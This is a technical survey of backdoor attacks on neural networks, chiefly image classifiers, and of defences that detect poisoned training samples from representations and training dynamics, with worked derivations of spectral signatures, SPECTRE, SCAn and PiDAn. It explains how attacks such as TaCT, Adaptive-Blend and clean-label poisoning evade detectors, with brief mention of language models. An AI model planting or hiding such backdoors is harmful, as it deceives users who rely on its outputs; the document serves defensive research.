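# Detecting and Removing Backdoors in Neural Networks by Coherence Optimisation and Training Dynamics

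## What a backdoor is and what a defender can examine

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered samples to the network's training data. In 2017, two groups showed that this works on modern networks. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a traffic-sign detector in *BadNets*, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The first defences appeared a year later, and there are now many. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) collected 183 papers for *SoK*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such defences.

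Some defences look for the altered samples by examining either how the trained network represents its data internally or how it learned each sample during training. Others can examine only the finished network.

### Classifiers, loss and representations

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one class from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

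A neural network is trained on a set of samples paired with labels. A loss function measures how far the network's output for a sample is from that sample's label, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss. This takes repeated passes through the training set, each called an epoch. A sample's loss trajectory is the sequence of its losses recorded after each epoch. Training dynamics is the broader term for how the model's response to each sample changes during training.

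A representation is the vector of activations that a layer, usually the last hidden one, produces for an input. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the output of the layer just before the final one. The final layer therefore classifies an image using only this vector.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some training images, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. On ordinary images, a detector trained without the altered copies averaged 90.0% accuracy and the backdoored detector averaged 89.3%. But the backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a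 real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

An owner who tests such a network on ordinary images will see nothing wrong, because none of the images contains the trigger. But in another version of the attack, which sent triggered signs to random wrong classes, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A triggered stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign can get the same label but produce quite different activations, and much of the work on detection builds on this difference.

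In this example, the speed-limit class is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The altered training images are called poisoned samples. Because their labels are wrong, this is a dirty-label attack; in a clean-label attack, the labels look correct. A backdoor is universal if the trigger works on inputs from any class, and source-specific if it works only on inputs from classes the attacker selected.

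An attacker can easily create a universal backdoor, even by accident. Tang and colleagues poisoned images from a single class of a traffic-sign dataset, amounting to 0.5% of the training set, and the trigger then sent 54.6% of images from all classes to the target label. An attacker has to take extra steps to confine a backdoor to its source class.

### Measuring an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. For a source-specific backdoor, it counts only inputs from the classes the attacker chose as sources. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high.

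For a defence that flags individual samples, the detection rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Some papers use other names. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues) calls the detection rate "detection accuracy". *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls the two rates "elimination rate" and "sacrifice rate".

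A low false positive rate can mislead when few training examples are poisoned. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 25 poisoned ones. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.2% flags about 100 clean images, so even if it catches all 25 poisoned ones, about four out of five flagged images are clean. Deleting 100 clean images from 50,000 does little harm, but the list of flagged images is weak evidence that someone tampered with the dataset.

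Papers measure the amount of poison against different totals. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set, while the target-class share is the same number divided by the size of the target class. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images, with exactly 5,000 in each of ten classes, according to Krizhevsky, who helped create it. On CIFAR-10, the target-class share is therefore ten times the poisoning rate.

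| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Target-class share (of the original 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 5% | 50% |

All four amounts occur in the literature. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, give both percentages for a dose of 25 images on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues use 150 by default. Gao and colleagues use 500 for most triggers, but 2,500 for one that did not reach a high success rate with fewer. On a dataset with 200 equal classes the factor would be 200, so a poisoning rate that sounds negligible could amount to a good part of the target class.

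A poisoning rate can be ambiguous even when its denominator is stated. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, added 100 poisoned images to a target class of 800 and reported that about 12.5% of the target data was poisoned. The poisoned images make up 11.1% of the enlarged class of 900 and about 5.9% of all the data used to train the two-class model. Some attacks also add triggered images with correct labels, which may or may not count as poison. One of the attacks of Qi and colleagues pairs 150 mislabelled images with 150 correctly labelled ones, so its poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is 0.3% if only the mislabelled images count and 0.6% if both sets do.

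### The attacks that recur

BadNets now refers to the simplest attack, a fixed patch combined with a wrong label. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect it, but a person inspecting the training images can spot both the patch and the label. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, spreads a faint overlay across the whole image, so the trigger is harder to notice and isn't confined to one spot that a defender could look for. Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced WaNet, which warps the image slightly and adds nothing to it. In their test with human inspectors, 38.6% of the warped images passed as genuine, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch. WaNet also undermines any defence that assumes the trigger is a patch. In the original version, the attacker controls both the training and the data, but later studies often use the warped images only as poisoned data.

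Clean-label attacks use correctly labelled poisoned examples, so a defender can't find them by looking for wrong labels. In the hidden trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and don't visibly contain the trigger, so the attacker can keep it secret until using it. This attack is limited to one source class and one target class, whereas Narcissus is universal, meaning its trigger works on inputs from any class. The Narcissus attacker needs to know only examples of the target class and poisons few of them, which makes the attack hard to detect. Zeng and colleagues argue that it is also hard to remove, because the trigger contains features as persistent as those of the target class itself, so attempts to erase the trigger damage accuracy before they succeed.

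The remaining two attacks target the model's representations. TaCT, by Tang and colleagues, is source-specific and uses cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In one experiment, the trigger redirected 97% of images from the source class but only 12.1% of images from other classes. Because the prediction no longer depends on the trigger alone, the representations of triggered images are harder to tell from those of clean images. Adaptive-Blend, by Qi and colleagues, also uses correctly labelled triggered images but keeps the backdoor universal. Poisoned and clean samples of the target class then mix in the representation space, whereas many detectors rely on the two forming separate clusters. The tradeoff is a lower success rate on CIFAR-10, 76.5% compared with 89.0% for plain Blend.

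### What defenders hold and what they can do with it

Abad and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defence. Sample detection identifies suspect training samples. Model detection classifies a trained network as backdoored or clean, and sometimes also identifies the infected class. Removal changes the network, or trains a new one, so that the trigger stops working. It is evaluated by the attack success rate and clean accuracy of the resulting network.

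Removing most of the poisoned images does not always remove the backdoor. Qi and colleagues tested Spectral Signature, an early detector that works on representations, against two attacks with 150 poisoned images each, then retrained the model on the remaining data. Against an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, the detector removed 63.5% of the poisoned images on average, and the attack success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1%. Against TaCT, it removed 62.9%, but the success rate barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.4%. About 55 poisoned images remained in both cases, which was still enough for TaCT to work.

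Which of these jobs a defender can attempt depends on what is available to examine.

| What the defender holds | What there is to examine | Defences this permits |
|---|---|---|
| The training data and the trained model | The representation of every training sample | Sample detection from representations, followed by retraining |
| Control of the training run | The loss of every sample, epoch by epoch | Sample detection from training dynamics; unlearning; modified training |
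| The trained model and a few clean samples | Weights, and responses to clean or synthetic inputs | Model detection, trigger reconstruction, pruning, fine-tuning |

Unlearning is further training that raises the loss on suspect samples, so that the model loses what it learned from them. Trigger reconstruction searches for a pattern that causes the model to assign inputs to one class. Pruning removes suspicious neurons, and fine-tuning continues training, typically on clean data.

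*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) scores training samples by how strongly they align with one another. It assumes a defender who has the model and all the training data but cannot control or observe the training process. Tang and colleagues also give the defender a set of clean samples 1% to 10% the size of the training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a defender who fully controls training but has no additional samples and does not know whether the data is poisoned. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes a defender who has a trained model and no data, and tries to determine only whether the model has a backdoor and which class it affects.

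The same division holds for language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes defenders who train on collected data from those who receive a finished model. Nguyen and Tran set training-time defences aside, noting that someone who downloads a model does not have its training data to inspect. This may be why most research effort has gone to finished models. Of the defences Abad and colleagues surveyed, nearly 60% work after training and 33% work during it.

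To use methods based on training dynamics, a defender must record the training run as it happens or repeat it, because the finished model's weights don't show how each sample's loss changed during training. Gao and colleagues train a first model in the ordinary way, only to log the loss of every sample. They use the logs to decide which samples to delete, then train a new model on the cleaned dataset.

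One training run may not be enough to separate poisoned samples from clean ones by loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean samples end up with losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold splits the data properly. Its method trains again on the half of the samples with the lowest loss, where the poison is more concentrated. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead isolates low-loss samples in early epochs and unlearns them later in training. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) counts it among the representative training-stage defences.

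Anyone with the training data and enough computing power can start a new run and log it, so holding the data and controlling the run are less distinct than the table suggests. But no amount of access is enough by itself to identify a backdoor. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. Every defence therefore has to assume some difference between poisoned and ordinary data. The oldest assumption among defences that examine the data is that poisoned samples differ from clean ones in the model's representations. NIST notes that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it.

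## Finding poisoned samples in a model's internal representations

In the traffic-sign example, the backdoored network assigns the speed-limit label both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a yellow square, but for different reasons. A real speed-limit sign activates features the network learned for speed limits, while a poisoned stop sign activates features of stop signs and of the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the last hidden layer. The network must represent ordinary stop signs and speed-limit signs differently to tell them apart, but it doesn't need to separate one speed-limit sign from another.

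They tested this by merging the sevens, eights and nines of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into a single class and poisoning it with fours, fives and sixes. The clustering algorithm separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, even though it could have split the merged class by digit instead.

Training also amplifies the trigger, because the trigger predicts the target label so well that the network learns to respond to it strongly, according to *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The paper's detection method failed on raw images. Chen and colleagues had a similar result on MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw images sorted 58.6% of them correctly, while clustering the activations sorted nearly all of them correctly.

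Tang and colleagues pasted triggers onto images that belonged to none of the classes, and networks with universal backdoors classified at least 98.7% of them as the target class. This suggests that the trigger largely determines the representation. Chen and colleagues, however, found that poisoned activations were close to those of the class the images came from. Detection can work in either case, as long as the representations of poisoned samples are separate from those of clean samples in the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability. Four methods published between 2018 and 2021 rely on it in different ways, and later methods build on them.

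### Splitting each class in two

In activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for each training sample as a vector, and groups the vectors by label. Distances become less informative when vectors have many dimensions, so the defender reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent directions in data. The k-means algorithm then splits each class in two. It places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

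K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender needs another test to tell whether either is poisoned. Comparing their sizes takes the least computation. In most of the experiments with 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters held 15% and 85% of the samples. Clean classes split more evenly, and the most uneven split was 30% to 70%. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), which builds on this method, flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. That limit would have flagged two of Chen and colleagues' clean classes.

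The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its samples. A score near 1 means two compact, distant clusters, while a score near 0 means that the division is largely arbitrary. For defenders without clean data to compare against, Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Of their own ten poisoned classes, three scored below 0.15 and would be missed at that threshold. A threshold of 0.10 would wrongly flag three of the same ten classes, which scored 0.11 without poison. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison.

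In the most reliable test, the defender removes one cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed samples. Clean samples mostly get the label they already had, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. Chen and colleagues divided the number of samples that kept their label by the number that went to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The test depends on poisoned samples being mislabelled. Poisoned images from a clean-label attack look like members of the target class, so the new network would probably give them the label they already had.

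Once the defender knows where the poisoned images came from, relabelling them and continuing training can repair the network. On MNIST this took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

Activation clustering requires neither clean samples nor the poisoning rate, but it assumes that poison makes up less than half of any class. Chen and colleagues tested it with 10% to 33% of a class poisoned. On traffic signs they could not plant a backdoor with 10% or less, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence about attacks that need only a few dozen images. The method also depends on class sizes. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of the ten MNIST classes and relabelled triggered images from them as the large class. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the large class was twice the size of the others, and 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.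 Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the method's reliance on class-wide statistics, which large classes dominate and small classes make noisy.

### Ranking samples along one direction

The spectral signatures method of Tran and colleagues gives each sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For each label, the defender subtracts the class mean from every representation and finds the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most, called the top principal direction. A sample's outlier score is the square of its component along v:

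score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the sample's representation and R̄ is the class mean. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the target class is unknown. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 of the 50,500 training images. At least 7,000 of the removed images are clean. Clean accuracy barely fell in the experiments, staying at about 92% to 93%.

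The method works only if v points from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Whether it does depends on the covariance matrix of the class, which records how much the representations vary in each direction. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the target class, counting the poisoned samples in the total. Let the clean samples have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, let the poisoned samples have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂, and let Δ = μ₁ − μ₂ be the gap between the means. The mean of the whole class is then

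μ = (1 − ε)μ₁ + εμ₂

The clean mean differs from μ by εΔ, and the poisoned mean differs from it by −(1 − ε)Δ. Measuring each group's variation around μ, and not around its own mean, adds the square of that offset. The clean group's covariance becomes Σ₁ + ε²ΔΔᵀ and the poisoned group's becomes Σ₂ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the groups by their shares gives

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + [(1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)²]ΔΔᵀ

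The bracket equals ε(1 − ε)(ε + 1 − ε), which is just ε(1 − ε). So

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within the groups. The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the gap and none perpendicular to it. When ε is small, this extra variance is nearly proportional to the number of poisoned samples.

Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn on classes with 800 clean and 400 poisoned images, a high poisoning rate of one third. Suppose the natural variance in the strongest direction of such a class is 4, and the gap is perpendicular to that direction, where there is almost no natural variance. The gap becomes the top principal direction only if ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² exceeds 4.

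| Poisoned samples added to 800 clean ones | ε | ε(1 − ε) | Gap needed to become the top direction | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.333 | 0.22 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 9.4 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 28 | 69 |

The standard deviation in the strongest direction is 2, so with four poisoned samples the two means would have to be about 14 standard deviations apart.

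The last column applies a lemma that Tran and colleagues proved. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the score separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. They did not try to minimise the constant 6, so smaller gaps may be enough. The guarantee is rather loose even when the gap is large enough. With 40 poisoned samples and 800 clean ones, it allows up to 38 clean samples above the threshold.

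In practice the gap can be large. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the centred representations, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. On their main network, a ResNet, the method left at most seven of 500 poisoned images in the training set, and retraining removed the backdoor. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 0 and 57, and retraining still reduced attack success to about the level of a network trained on clean data. The most poisoned images remained in the tests where the backdoor had been weakest before filtering. In one test on a second type of network, VGG, the method left 23 of 500.

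*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the score to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data.

### Allowing for natural variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) got worse results from spectral signatures in *SPECTRE*. They changed one pixel in images of trucks, labelled the images as deer, and retrained a CIFAR-10 network after each defence. The table shows the attack success rates.

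| Poisoned images (share of the original 5,000) | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 (5%) | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 (2.5%) | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because the method deleted clean deer images and left the poisoned ones. The result for 250 images conflicts with what Tran and colleagues found. The two teams used different class pairs, and Tran and colleagues used larger triggers, which may account for some of the difference. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

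Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to clean data varying much more in some directions than in others. The gap between clean and poisoned samples often lies in a direction where clean data varies very little. They therefore whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Suppose that 40 of 840 samples are poisoned and that the gap is 3, in a direction where the natural variance is 0.04. Before whitening, the gap adds a variance of about 0.4, which is easy to miss if the strongest direction has a variance of 4. Whitening divides the gap by the natural standard deviation of 0.2, making it 15. The gap then adds a variance of about 10 to a natural variance of 1.

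Whitening requires the covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned ones. The ordinary covariance of the mixture includes the gap term, so whitening with it also shrinks the gap. Every direction then has the same variance, and the top direction is arbitrary, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out. SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, which approximately recovers the clean covariance even when a fraction ε of the samples is corrupt. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the method removed none without whitening, 51 with the ordinary covariance and 124 with the robust one.

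The number of samples the robust estimator needs grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had 5,000 clean samples, which is far too few. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k strongest directions of the class before it estimates anything. The gap may be lost if k is too small, and the estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large, so the algorithm tries a range of values and keeps the one that produces the highest average outlier score. Running the same search on every class also identifies the target class, and the result was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

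The outlier score itself covers more than one direction. For a whitened representation h, it is

score(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of the whitened mixture, ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With α = 0, all directions have equal weight. As α grows, the top direction gets more weight, until the others no longer matter. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, that setting removed all of them, while scoring by the top direction alone left 118.

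Using several directions also helps when an attacker puts different triggers in different poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues changed one pixel in half of the poisoned images and a different pixel in the other half, then used both pixels at test time. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time after filtering with spectral signatures and 0.0% after filtering with SPECTRE.

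They also report that clustering failed against their pixel attacks, but this is not a fair test of activation clustering because they ran a simplified version that deleted randomly chosen samples from one cluster.

SPECTRE needs no clean samples, but it needs ε, both for the robust estimate and for setting the number of samples to delete. Hayase and colleagues define ε as the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones in the target class. With 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, their ε is 10%, whereas the mixture formula uses 500/5,500, or 9.1%. In their experiments, they delete 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would have to guess.

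SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, avoids the guess by estimating natural variation from a small set of clean images. It treats each representation as the sum of a class mean and a variation, and assumes the variation has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for example, a smile or a change of lighting should alter one person's representation much as it alters another's. One covariance matrix, C, can then describe the variation in all classes.

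For each class, SCAn compares how well the data are described by one Gaussian distribution with covariance C and by two Gaussians with different means and the same covariance C. To fit the two Gaussians, it assigns the samples to two groups at random, estimates the group means m₁ and m₂, and projects every sample onto C⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), the direction that best separates the groups relative to natural variation. It then regroups the samples by which side of a threshold they fall on, re-estimates the means, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Multiplying by C⁻¹ has much the same effect here as whitening does in SPECTRE.

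A likelihood ratio then measures how much the second Gaussian improves the fit. Let m be the mean of the whole class and m(r) the mean of the group to which SCAn assigned representation r. The statistic is

J = Σ [(r − m)ᵀC⁻¹(r − m) − (r − m(r))ᵀC⁻¹(r − m(r))]

where the sum runs over all representations in the class. Two means will generally fit better than one, even for clean data, so SCAn compares each class's J with the median over all classes. It flags a class whose normalised distance from that median exceeds e², or about 7.4. This works only while most classes are clean. With clean images amounting to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss infected classes when the attacker planted eight or more triggers, each with its own target class.

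Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect TaCT, their source-specific attack, in which poisoned and clean images mix in the strongest directions. They compared SCAn with activation clustering on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, setting each method to catch 95% of infected classes. Neither method flagged any clean class when the backdoor was universal, but against TaCT, activation clustering flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail against TaCT, but give no figures.

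The clean set can be very small. In one test, clean images amounting to 0.3% of the dataset were enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. But it needs a fair number of poisoned samples. When Tang and colleagues ran it on inputs arriving one at a time, they estimated that it had to process about 50 triggered images before it could detect further ones reliably.

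Natural subgroups can raise the statistic too. In a face dataset, classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the infected ones.

### Overlapping groups and shared means

All four methods have trouble when the attacker brings the poisoned representations close to the clean ones. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures against their hidden trigger attack and gave the algorithm the poisoned class's label. It flagged 135 images for each class pair. In most pairs, these included none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the best case they included almost half. *Checkerboard* (2026), a newer clean-label attack, reduced the detection rate of spectral signatures to 0%, while the method still flagged 15% to 19% of clean images.

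Poisoned samples can be detected even when their labels are correct. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on clean-label attacks in which the poisoned training images carried a visible patch in each corner, and it removed every poisoned image, even when there were only 62. They did not test it on the hidden trigger attack, whose training images show no trigger.

Wang and colleagues measured how much poisoned and clean samples overlap for three pairs of traffic signs. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that fits a boundary between two groups, using labels that marked which samples were poisoned. It classified only 68% to 77% of the samples correctly. Activation clustering would have to separate such data without labels.

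Two groups can also differ in shape while having the same mean. Δ is then zero, so the mixture covariance is just the weighted average of the two groups' covariances. In that case, spectral signatures can find the poisoned samples only if they spread unusually far in some direction. If they vary less than the clean ones, they get low scores and stay in the training set. K-means does no better, because the two groups share a centre. SPECTRE might still catch poisoned samples that spread in directions where clean ones barely vary, because whitening magnifies those directions.

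SCAn models the clean and poisoned groups with the same covariance, so it can tell them apart only by their means, as Wang and colleagues point out. With PiDAn, they try to use differences in the groups' shapes. They assume that clean and poisoned representations lie close to different linear subspaces, meaning that each group varies mainly within its own set of directions, even when the two groups overlap.

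## How coherence optimisation scores each training sample

A linear subspace is a flat set that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane in three-dimensional space. PiDAn assumes that the deep layers of a network place each kind of object near its own subspace, and that poisoned samples lie near a different subspace from clean samples with the same label. Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, took the first assumption from research on ordinary networks and the second from activation clustering, where poisoned and clean activations formed separate groups. But separate groups can lie in the same subspace, so the second assumption needs its own evidence.

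### Evidence for two subspaces

Wang and colleagues tested whether representations are flat, using a measure adapted from *Why Deep Learning Works* (Brahma, Wu and She, 2016). Their flattening metric compares the straight-line distance between every pair of samples with the length of the shortest path that steps from neighbour to neighbour through the data. The two distances agree when the data are flat, but the path is longer when the data lie on a curved surface because it follows the curve. The metric is roughly one minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so perfectly flat data score 0. In a clean network trained on traffic signs, the scores fell from layer to layer.

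| Layer | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| Intermediate | 0.155 | 0.250 |
| Last | 0.041 | 0.083 |

In the last layer of backdoored networks, clean members of the target class scored between 0.078 and 0.098 and poisoned ones between 0.084 and 0.110, so each group is nearly flat. The groups also overlap, since the support vector machine from the previous section distinguished poisoned from clean samples with only 68% to 77% accuracy on the same three pairs of signs.

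But a set can be flat in this sense without being confined to a subspace. A solid ball, for example, fills all the available dimensions. The metric is also computed separately for each group, so two groups could both score near 0 while lying in the same subspace.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence for the first half of the premise. Cohen and colleagues measured how many dimensions a class effectively occupies in AlexNet, an image classifier that Wang and colleagues also used. The average fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 in the final feature layer. It fell very little in an untrained network with the same structure, so most of the reduction comes from learning. However, effective dimension here counts only the variation that affects how easily a flat boundary can separate one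 class from others. A class with an effective dimension of 20 can still vary a little in every other direction. Cohen and colleagues also compared whole classes in clean networks, not two groups with the same label.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) comes closer to supporting the second half of the claim. Ordinary training tends to arrange a network's last-layer representations in a highly symmetric pattern, and in the paper's experiments, planting a trigger broke that symmetry. Poisoning therefore seems to change the geometry, but broken symmetry is a much weaker finding than two distinct subspaces.

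In their theory, Wang and colleagues write each representation as x = z + e, where z lies in the subspace of its group and e is information common to all classes, which they treat as noise. They assume that e is orthogonal to z, reasoning that any overlap would help classification and so belong in z.

### Turning representations into weights

PiDAn works on one class at a time. The defender collects the last-layer representations of all m training samples with that label, subtracts a mean estimated from clean test samples, and scales each vector to length 1. This requires some trusted samples as well as the model and the training data. Wang and colleagues don't specify the order of subtraction and scaling, but scaling has to come last because their later proof requires vectors of length 1.

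Centring on clean samples puts the clean group around the origin, whereas poisoned samples would shift the mean of the whole class towards themselves. Scaling removes differences in activation strength, leaving only direction. The coherence of two samples i and j, written ρᵢⱼ, is the inner product of the scaled samples, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the samples point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

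Next, the defender estimates the clean subspace without knowing which samples are clean. PiDAn takes the k strongest principal directions of the whole class as the columns of a matrix P. Wang and colleagues expect poisoned samples to vary less than clean ones, because there are usually fewer of them and the attacker wants them to be inconspicuous. The strongest directions should therefore lie closer to the clean subspace than to the poisoned one, which is all the method requires of P.

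Let X be the matrix whose columns are the m scaled samples, each a vector of n numbers. Multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps the part that lies in the chosen directions, and multiplying it by I − PPᵀ keeps the remainder. PiDAn looks for a vector a, with one weight per sample, that solves

maximise aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa subject to aᵀa = 1

The product Xa is the weighted sum of all the samples, and the objective is the squared length of that sum after removing everything in P. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so giving one sample more weight leaves less for the others. The objective is largest when most of the weight goes to samples whose remainders (what is left of them after the removal) are long and point in the same direction. A sample whose remainder points the opposite way gets a negative weight.

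If P matched the clean subspace exactly, clean samples would have no remainder. Giving them weight would use up the budget without lengthening the sum, so they would get zero weight and the poisoned samples would share the whole budget. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) applies a similar idea to trained models, suppressing a class's own features so that the trigger's contribution remains.

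The solution is the eigenvector of Xᵀ(I − PPᵀ)X with the largest eigenvalue, λ, and standard software can compute it directly. Because −a is a solution whenever a is, only the sizes and relative signs of the weights are meaningful.

This matrix is m by m, where m is the number of samples, so a full decomposition takes computation proportional to m³. Wang and colleagues mistakenly describe it as n by n, where n is the number of features, and estimate the computation as proportional to n³. The error is harmless for a class of 1,200 images with 4,096 features each, because the matrix is smaller than they state. For a class of 100,000 images with 512 features each, it would have ten billion entries. A defender can avoid building it by decomposing the n-by-n matrix (I − PPᵀ)XXᵀ(I − PPᵀ), which has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and then projecting the samples onto its top eigenvector.

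### Ten samples in two dimensions

Suppose a class has eight clean samples, all at (1, 0), and two poisoned samples at (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees from the clean ones. This example omits the centring because it would move the identical clean samples to the origin, where they have no direction. P consists of a single direction.

To find it, sum the products of the coordinates over all ten samples:

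XXᵀ = [8.5, 0.866; 0.866, 1.5]

The eigenvalues are 8.61 and 1.39. The eigenvector for the larger one is 6.9 degrees from the clean samples and 53.1 degrees from the poisoned ones, so P is much closer to the clean direction, as the method requires.

Only one direction is left after removing P, the one at right angles to it. Along this direction each clean sample has a remainder of −sin 6.9°, or −0.121, and each poisoned sample has a remainder of sin 53.1°, or 0.799. The squares of the ten remainders add up to 1.39, which is λ. Dividing each remainder by √1.39 makes the squares add up to 1 and gives the weights:

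- clean samples: −0.10
- poisoned samples: 0.68

With the true clean direction as P, the weights would have been 0 and 0.71. The estimated P and the exact one both separate the groups perfectly, but the gap between the groups is larger with the estimated P (0.78) than with the exact one (0.71). The gap therefore doesn't always grow as P gets closer to the clean subspace, although Wang and colleagues report that it does.

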